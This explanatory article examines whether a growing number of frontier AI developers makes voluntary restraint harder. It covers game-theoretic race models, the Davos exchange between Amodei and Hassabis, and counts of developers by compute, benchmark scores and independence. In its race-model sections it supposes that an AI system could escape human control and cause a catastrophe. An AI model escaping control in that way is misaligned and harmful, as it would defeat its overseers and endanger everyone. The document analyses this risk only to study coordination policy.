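# The number of frontier AI developers and whether they can coordinate on restraint

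## The argument that more rivals make restraint harder

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or close to the highest capability available at the time. A handful of organisations could do this in 2020. By 2026 many firms in the United States and China, and at least one in Europe, were working at or near that level. According to a common argument, each added rival makes it harder for developers to hold back voluntarily, until at some point they stop holding back at all. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

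### What restraint consists of, and who bears the risk

To train a frontier model, a developer runs a computation on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff then test it, fix what they can, and release it, usually as a paid service. Better models bring in more money. Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes to the models' rising ability.

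Self-restraint is a developer's choice to go slower, hold back a release or spend more on safety than its private advantage would dictate. Testing a product because customers insist on it does not count. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what responsible conduct involves: testing safety and security during development, studying a system's likely social effects before release, delaying release until the developer has established that the system is safe enough, and abandoning projects that fail a high standard. All of this takes staff and money. A firm can also lose the advantage of being first, which may include scarce chips, data and researchers as well as customers who find it a nuisance to switch. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research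 and learn from its mistakes. If so, speed is worth less than the argument assumes, and a developer gives up less by holding back.

One firm's haste can harm people outside the firm. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The risk to pedestrians and other drivers is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account. Firms tend to spend too little on preventing harms they will not pay for.

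Harm from frontier AI could reach the other developers too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose work can set off a disaster that wipes out both, for instance through an AI system that escapes human control. In the model, the danger at any moment depends only on the most advanced technology, so a firm that stops alone remains exposed to the same disaster for as long as its rival keeps going. It also gives up further gains and loses profits to the rival.

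### Two games that look alike

Game theorists describe such a situation by listing each player's choices and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Two games come up often in discussions of AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone cooperate rather than everyone defect. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they do not.

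A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, derives both games from one small model. Developers A and B each either hold back or race to build an AI far more capable than people. If neither races, nothing changes and each gets 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets −100, but that if the winner loses control of what it has built, which has some probability, both get −900. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gains and losses from winning or losing cancel, and only the risk of losing control remains.

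If the probability of losing control is 5%, a developer that races alone can expect a payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, and the one that holds back can expect −140. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 50 instead of 0 if B holds back and −45 instead of −140 if B races. The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves both worse off than if neither had. A developer that breaks away from joint restraint gains 50 and imposes an externality of −140 on its rival.

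Now raise the probability of losing control to 20% and leave everything else as it was.

| Assurance game (20% risk) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A races** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

Racing alone now has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so A prefers to hold back if B does. If B races, A still prefers to race, since −180 is better than −260. Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. In this example, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 80/180, or about 44%.

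Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × W is greater than p × D, where W is the value of winning, D is the size of the catastrophe and p is the probability of losing control. This means p must be below W / (W + D). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division by a different route. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

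Much of the disagreement about AI races is about these quantities. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, holds that no deal could work unless the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%. Under the rule above, that is the right figure for someone who thinks winning would be as good as catastrophe would be bad. A reader of the post defended a similar valuation, arguing that the winner might shape the whole future to its own values. Ash also stresses the fear of being beaten. That fear does not change the threshold, because it plays no part in a developer's choice when its rival is holding back, but it does raise the confidence a developer needs before holding back itself. The model also assumes that disaster is equally likely whether one developer races or both do, a simplification that formal race models often drop.

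### The exchange at Davos

On 20 January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get things right, and that this "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, or a little longer, said he preferred Hassabis's slower forecast of five to ten years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and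 Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

The original news report, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, adds an answer from another panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with that reply and pair it with "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," which they and Transformer both credit to Amodei. The Forum's transcript, Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) and the transcript Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* all attribute those words to Hassabis. The misattribution changes little, because Amodei had already said he wanted more time, but only Hassabis answered a question about what he would favour if everyone else stopped.

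Transformer described the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would like to slow down and neither will do it alone. That description fits the assurance game equally well. In both games, developers prefer joint restraint to joint racing, and a developer that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped and it could carry on unopposed, and nobody asked Hassabis about that case. A player in either game would welcome a pause that everybody joins, so his "I think so" is weak evidence that the race is an assurance game. Amodei's insistence on enforcement toward China suggests that he expects the other side to gain from cheating, but his ease about Hassabis suggests that a mutual understanding would be enough between their two companies.

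What developers need in order to coordinate depends on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to hold back is worthless because each side gains by breaking it, so something such as a penalty has to change the payoffs. In an assurance game, each developer needs only good reason to believe that the others are holding back. Verifying this is still hard, but nobody has to force the developers to comply, because each prefers to hold back if the others do.

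### The argument in three premises

The case that growing numbers defeat restraint can be set out as follows.

1. The number of frontier developers has risen.
2. Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain as that number rises.
3. No outside force makes up the difference.

Therefore voluntary restraint fails.

The premises don't establish that restraint will fail, because it can become harder and still be possible. That conclusion follows only if restraint has become too hard with the current number of developers.

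Checking whether the number of frontier developers has risen requires a rule for how near the top a developer must be to count, and the same rule must apply to 2020 and 2026. It also matters whether the newcomers are close competitors or distant followers. A measure that weights developers by size can stay flat while the simple count rises.

The claim that more rivals make restraint harder is causal, and it needs evidence from several sources. Experimenters can have groups of different sizes play the same game, and theorists can add players to a model and see what changes. The historical record can show whether developers cut testing or hurried releases after a new competitor arrived, and whether they gave the competitor as the reason. The historical evidence is hard to interpret because models became more capable and more profitable in the same years as the number of developers grew. If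 developers also came to see the danger as greater, restraint should have become easier according to the tables above, which could hide a real effect of adding rivals.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a developer that cooperates when the others do not, small gains from exploiting those who cooperate, and large shared losses if everyone defects. A new rival makes restraint harder only if it worsens at least one of these. Trust is the obvious candidate. At a public conversation in Paris in February 2025, the moderator asked Hassabis and Amodei whether a small group of leading founders could still agree on terms, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just shown that catching up was easier than people had thought. Hassabis replied that advances like DeepSeek's showed the need for international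 dialogue. In an interview with Axios (2025) that same week, he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach.

Markets, courts, governments or physical limits might offset the pressure that competition puts on restraint. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that the usual pressures on firms were strong enough in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay less for a dangerous one, and it was unclear who would be liable if an autonomous system harmed the public. Microsoft had by then asked for regulation of facial recognition, which would require every company to invest in safeguards.

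News from 2026 gives some support, at least in the United States, to the premise that no outside body makes developers slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers looking for somebody to slow them down and a Trump administration that has largely resisted binding rules. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that September. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes developers competing for limited supplies of memory chips, other semiconductors and energy. These shortages slow development without any agreement among rivals, but they don't make developers spend the extra time on safety. Evidence against the premise would be a case where a regulator, court or insurer made a developer delay a model or test it for longer than planned.

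### Two instead of one, and ten instead of two

The premise that more developers make restraint harder often combines two claims, that two developers are worse than one and that ten are worse than two, which need separate evidence. A sole developer has no rivals to beat or wait for, so it can stop whenever it wants, though it may still take more risk than the public would like because it does not count harm to outsiders. A second developer creates the strategic problem in both tables above, where each developer's best choice depends on what the other does, and this problem already exists when a tenth developer joins.

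The effect of adding a tenth developer depends on which game describes the situation. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two developers already race, so adding eight more doesn't change the outcome. If that model were right, the growth in the number of developers since 2020 would explain little about whether they hold back, although it might still affect how much danger they create.

In the assurance game, adding rivals can do more harm. If a developer needs to be at least 44% sure that nobody else will race, as in the example, then one rival that is 90% likely to hold back is reassuring enough. With nine equally trustworthy rivals, each deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the developer races. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a related objection to any slowdown, that pressure mostly discourages careful companies while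 reckless ones reach advanced AI first. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is reckless.

That calculation depends on the rivals deciding independently, and they may not. If developers watch one another, one firm's decision to stop can lead the rest to stop. Fudenberg and Koh mainly compare a monopolist with two firms, but they note that one of their results, an upper limit on how far competing firms push the technology before they stop, extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it and follow the same reasoning, down to a last firm that also prefers to stop. This requires every firm to see at once when another has stopped, and to be sure that the others are rational. A developer that cannot see inside its competitors' data centres cannot be sure that either condition holds.

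## How many frontier developers there are, and how the set grew from 2020 to 2026

The argument's first premise is that the number of frontier developers has risen. Whether that is true depends on how "frontier developer" is defined. At the end of 2026 there were three under a strict definition and about a dozen under a loose one.

Lawmakers mostly count developers that have trained a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Analysts more often count those whose models score close to the best. A stricter count includes only developers that have had the best model at some point. One can also count independent decision-makers, treating two firms as one if either controls the other.

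### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. Compute thresholds suit lawmakers because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and because larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

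By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers.

| Developer | Country | Models at or above 10^25 | Largest estimate (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 15 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 46 |
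| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 |

OpenAI was the only developer above the line in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Google and Inflection joined it by the end of that year. Eight more developers followed in 2024, and Huawei became the twelfth in the spring of 2025. By this rule the premise is true, and most of the growth happened in 2024.

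The total depends heavily on the threshold. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco were within about 10% of it, and doubling it would remove those three and Nvidia, leaving eight. At California's threshold of 10^26, only two developers clearly remain on Epoch's estimates. Epoch put xAI's Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it called the second figure speculative. OpenAI and Google may also qualify. Epoch gave no figure for eight of their models, and judged them to be over the lower threshold from their performance and the two companies' hardware.

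Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, and uses the curves to estimate the compute of other models. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

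Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is among the 12, though both were among the strongest Chinese developers by 2025. A developer that gets more capability from each operation can come close to the frontier while staying under the compute threshold. Training compute also reflects little of what a developer does after the main training run, or of how much computation a model uses to answer, which matters a great deal for models that reason at length before replying.

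A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as chips get cheaper. Cottier and Owen (2025) forecast 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. In its own database, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. This keeps the label meaningful over time, but it can't show whether the frontier has become more crowded, because there are only five places at any moment.

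### Distance from the best model

Judging developers by test scores puts the efficient ones back in the frontier set. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, introduced on 27 October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the best score each of seven developers had on that version in November.

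| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 15 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

Anthropic's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's and Google's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Meta's score comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which puts Google's model nine points ahead of Meta's.

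Three developers are within 5 points of the best, four within 15 and five within 20. The last two counts are minimums because the table leaves out xAI and Alibaba, which also had strong models that autumn. Google and Meta are exactly at the edge of their bands, so a one-point change could move either of them out. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 59 to 60 in the weeks after its release.

The count was quite different two months earlier. In late September, on version 4.3, Anthropic scored 58, OpenAI 53, Xiaomi and xAI 46 each, Zhipu 45, Moonshot 44, DeepSeek 39 and Mistral 38. Artificial Analysis had given Meta 48 and Alibaba 40 on the same version on 7 September. Counting Anthropic, two developers were within 5 points of the top score, seven within 15 and ten within 20. Google was probably an eleventh within 20, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked it seventh among developers, just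 behind Zhipu, on version 4.2 on 4 September.

Part of the difference is real, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in between, but much of it comes from the change of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, or will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The new version draws 60% of its weight from tests whose questions or answers are private, up from 45%. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen, so the old version may have overstated the ability of models tuned to its public questions. But version 5 also includes more science, where open-weights models were furthest behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 34% of the tasks on a new test of scientific research, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, although it came first on a test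 of command-line work.

The order of two models can reverse from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 3 September. Four days later, on version 4.3, they tied at 53, and on version 5 Astra led by 8. Neither model had changed, so a count that mixes scores from different versions is unreliable. The order can also depend on settings. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One step below that, it scores 62, level with Astra. In this case the choice of setting doesn't change the count, because the same developers stay inside each band.

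Ratings by human voters show smaller gaps between developers. Visitors to the Arena website choose the better of two anonymous answers to the same question, and the site turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic led with a rating of 1,503. Close behind were xAI and Google, at 1,495 and 1,494, while OpenAI stood at 1,481. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had 1,449 and 1,424. By the usual chess formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters should prefer its model about 53% of the time, and even its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means only 61%. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google led with 1,527, Meta had 1,511 and Anthropic 1,506. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu were all within 45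 points of the lead.

IT之家 warns that Arena votes measure what users like and are not an objective test of ability. They are therefore a better guide to which developers compete for the same customers than to which could build something dangerous, for which they are a poor guide. Artificial Analysis scores Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 1,809 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,733 on one of its tests of work tasks, the reverse of their order on the Arena. The number of developers within a given distance of the best depends on the test, version and cut-off chosen, and can range from two to eleven for autumn 2026 alone.

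### Developers that have held the lead

Epoch's Capabilities Index is better for comparisons over several years. It combines dozens of tests using a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. From March 2023 to September 2026, every model that set a new record on the index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The number of leaders stayed at three while the count by compute grew from one to 12.

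The lead has changed hands often within that group. Epoch AI also tracks the record among models that answer without lengthy reasoning first, which changed hands three times in five months. Google set it in September 2024 with 132.7, Anthropic took it in October with 134.3, Google regained it in December with 135.2, and OpenAI took it in February 2025 with 137.6. The ranges of uncertainty around neighbouring records overlap, so it is hard to be sure who was ahead on a given day. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra held the overall record at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

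The Artificial Analysis index also changed during 2026, so scores from different versions in the table below are not comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leader | Next developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | OpenAI 50 | Anthropic 49 |
| Soon after | 4.0 | Google 57 | Anthropic 53 |
| 3 September | before 4.2 | Anthropic 66 | OpenAI 61 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Anthropic and OpenAI 53 | Meta 48 |
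| 27 October | 5 | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57 |
| Early November | 5 | Google 59 | Anthropic 58 |
| 17 November | 5 | Anthropic 65 | OpenAI 62 |

The two earliest rows come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google ranked seventh among developers on 4 September and first about two months later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported Google's loss of the lead to Anthropic soon after that. A count of developers within 5 points of the best would have left Google out in September, when it was presumably already well into work on the model that took the lead.

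Counting past leaders avoids that mistake, but it can include developers that have stopped competing, and it leaves out close followers. Whether followers matter depends on the model of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing developer adds no danger until it catches up. In the assurance game, a follower that could overtake a paused leader gives the leader a reason to keep racing. A count of three covers the developers that create the most danger today, but a larger count is needed to cover the rivals a leader must worry about if it slows down.

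### Independent decision-makers

A count of developers that could coordinate on restraint might include only organisations that can make their own decisions about it. Google and DeepMind would then count as one developer in 2020, even though they had separate research groups, because Alphabet owned both. Alphabet merged the groups in 2023. xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in 2026, but this did not change the count because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own and Elon Musk already ran both companies.

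Minority stakes are harder to classify. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Court documents from early 2025 showed Google with about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in 2024. Counting an investor and the company it partly owns as one developer would merge Google with Anthropic and cut the three leaders to two. That seems too strict, since Google cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, and the two have been taking the lead from each other. Cloud contracts may give more leverage than shares. Anthropic trains its models largely on chips from Amazon and Google, and a supplier could slow Anthropic down by withholding them, even if the supplier owned no shares.

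A rule about independence doesn't consider capability, so unless it is combined with one of the other rules, it includes every independent firm that trains a model. Lists in the press often follow no clear rule. In the spring of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* referred to "five major frontier labs", counting Microsoft and OpenAI separately and leaving out Meta. The "Frontier Five" in an analyst note by PitchBook (2026), a provider of data on private companies, were Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up. Google and Meta are missing because they are publicly traded. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are on both lists.

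### The effective number

A simple count gives OpenAI, with eight models over 10^25 FLOP, the same weight as Aramco, with one. The effective number corrects for this by weighting rivals by size. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N_eff = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

Here s₁ is the first developer's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. If four developers each have a quarter, the squares add up to a quarter and the effective number is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.06. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how concentrated a market is.

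Epoch's list has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI has 8 of them, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, while five developers have 2 each and four have 1 each. The squares of these counts add up to 64 + 36 + 25 + 5 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 149. Dividing 33², or 1,089, by 149 gives an effective number of about 7.3, so the models are about as concentrated as they would be among seven developers with equal shares.

A small newcomer raises the effective number only a little. If DeepSeek had entered with one model, the simple count would have gone from 12 to 13 and the effective number from 7.3 to 7.7. If OpenAI had instead released a ninth model, the effective number would have fallen to about 7.0, although no developer had left.

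The effective number of developers depends heavily on how size is measured. If each developer's size is its largest training run, as estimated in the first table, the effective number is only about 3.3, because Grok-3 alone accounts for half the total. That is certainly too low, since Epoch had no figures for the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Measuring size by revenue or chips owned would give different results. The effective number is useful for estimating how many developers share most of the business or computing power. It is a bad measure of how many could wreck an agreement, because a small developer close enough to the frontier can do that as well as a large one.

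### From GPT-3 to the first rivals, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts only five models above 10^23 FLOP by 2020, up from two in 2017, and the earliest were built to play games. The other organisations working at this scale were Google, its sister company DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook, all of which were already large or had a rich owner. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters in 2021, and DeepMind announced one with 280 billion that December. The first Chinese models of comparable size came out the same year, from Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute. OpenAI was one of the few developers that sold access to its largest models, and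 for a time it had little competition.

The next group were new companies. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former DeepMind and Google researchers founded Inflection and Adept in 2022, a few months after Character began. Most of the other well-known developers started in 2023, when the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, released the previous November, was drawing investors to the field. These include Mistral in Paris, xAI in the United States, Moonshot in Beijing, and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, an offshoot of a hedge fund.

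Epoch's count of models trained with more than 10^23 operations rose from five in 2020 to 32 in 2022. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, so few of the developers that had reached GPT-3's scale could match GPT-4 at first. At the end of 2023, three developers, all American, had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

### Catching up and overtaking, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Epoch knew of 127 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably were. Eight developers reached 10^25 FLOP that year (see the first table). Meta let anyone download the parameters of its largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, which gave firms that couldn't train such a model access to one nearly as capable as GPT-4.

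DeepSeek then showed that a developer could get close to the frontier with much less money. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, at the end of 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, which was V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step. R1 nearly matched the results of OpenAI's o1, the best-known model of that type, and DeepSeek published R1's parameters. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips than expected. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) puts the resulting loss in market value at $589 billion, a figure that newspapers had given for Nvidia alone.

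In January 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index. Soon after, Zhipu's GLM-5 was seven points behind the leader. Meta, which had fallen back after disappointing results in 2025, dropped the Llama name and began a new line, Muse, in April 2026. By August, Meta and SpaceX had rejoined the leading group, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), which also reported that SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Meta was third on the Artificial Analysis index. By the end of that month the phone maker Xiaomi, which had published its first language model only in 2025, was level with xAI on the same index.

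Chinese developers released more models in the autumn. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed new models from Tencent and Moonshot, and Alibaba claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests. In the same weeks, Baidu and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded in 2025, released cheaper models that were not meant to lead. A small model from Thinking Machines scored 20 on version 5 of the index, when the best model had 65. More developers were releasing models than ever before, but the gap on that index between the top three and everybody else had also widened.

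### Where the developers are

The table below groups the developers by region at five dates. No single rule for who counts as a frontier developer covers the whole period, because nobody had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2020, and Epoch's list of models above that threshold ends in 2025.

| Date | Rule | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Best-known developers of large language models | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, Facebook | Huawei, Baidu, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | DeepMind (under Alphabet) | – |
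| End of 2023 | At least 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI, Google, Inflection | – | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | At least 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei | Mistral | Aramco |
| September 2026 | In Artificial Analysis' standard comparison | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Thinking Machines | Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax | Mistral | – |
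| November 2026 | Within 20 points of the best on version 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Moonshot | – | – |

The September row uses the 13 developers whose models Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* showed by default, out of 644 models. The November row draws only on the seven developers with scores in the earlier table, so xAI and Alibaba might also belong in it.

No rule in the table supports the occasional claim that there are "many European firms" at the frontier. Mistral was the only independent European developer above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and in late September 2026 it was 20 points behind Anthropic, at the edge of the widest band. The claim has some truth if the threshold is much lower. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes 45 models above 10^23 FLOP to the European Union and 41 to the United Kingdom, where DeepMind has its headquarters, though over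 half of the models on that list came from the United States and about a quarter from China. GPT-3 passed that threshold in 2020, so a developer that first reached it in 2026 was years behind.

Whether an outside force could make up for competition depends partly on where developers are based. Seven of the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 were American, so one country's law could in principle have bound most of them. Under looser counting rules, there are enough Chinese developers that an arrangement among American firms would leave out several close followers.

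### Why developers enter

Most founders of new developers learned the work at an older one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Mistral's three from DeepMind and Meta, and Character's two from Google. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, staffed xAI with researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. It is hard to learn how to run a large training job from published papers, because much of the skill is knowing which experiments fail. When a few experienced people leave, they take that knowledge with them, and investors have been willing to fund them before they have a product.

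Reaching a given level of ability also gets cheaper every year, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations for the same result. Epoch allows for this when it infers compute from scores. For example, it noted that Gemini 2.0 Pro had probably needed less compute than its scores would have implied for an older model. Newcomers also know what is possible. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile, so DeepSeek did not have to find that out.

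Published weights lower the cost of entry further, because a firm can download a model and adapt it for a small part of what the original training cost. Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point in 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen family has since become the most downloaded in the world. Published weights have added many firms that build on frontier models but few that train them. Developers may also be publishing the weights of their most capable models less often, since Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max to itself and promised to publish only smaller versions.

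In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a better model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer then doesn't have to repeat the expensive work behind those answers, such as months of correction by human experts. DeepSeek described distilling R1 into smaller models built from Qwen and Llama. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had also used the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Distillation works best for catching up, because a developer that learns mainly from a rival's answers has little left to learn from them once it draws level. This may be one reason why there are few leaders and many followers some months behind.

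These causes all make it easier to get near the frontier than to pass it, so they raise counts based on compute or distance from the frontier much more than the count of developers that have led.

### Why developers leave

The largest training runs have grown faster than most start-ups can afford. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 had two years earlier. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and by November had trained a model with about half of GPT-4's compute. To stay near the frontier, it would have had to raise much more within about a year, with little revenue to show investors.

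In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff. It paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection's investors got their money back, and the smaller company went on selling software to businesses. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. Google made one with Character in August, reportedly for about $2.7 billion, and Character's founders returned to Google, where they had worked before.

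Such deals resemble takeovers but leave the smaller company in existence, which can keep them outside merger rules. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team did count as a merger, and then allowed it. These deals also distort the counts of developers. Epoch still includes Inflection, with two models, among its 12 developers. Removing it leaves 11 and lowers the effective number from 7.3 to 6.6.

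Inflection's exit also added a new developer to the field. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and in 2025 his group released language models it had trained itself. Microsoft had for years relied mainly on OpenAI's models.

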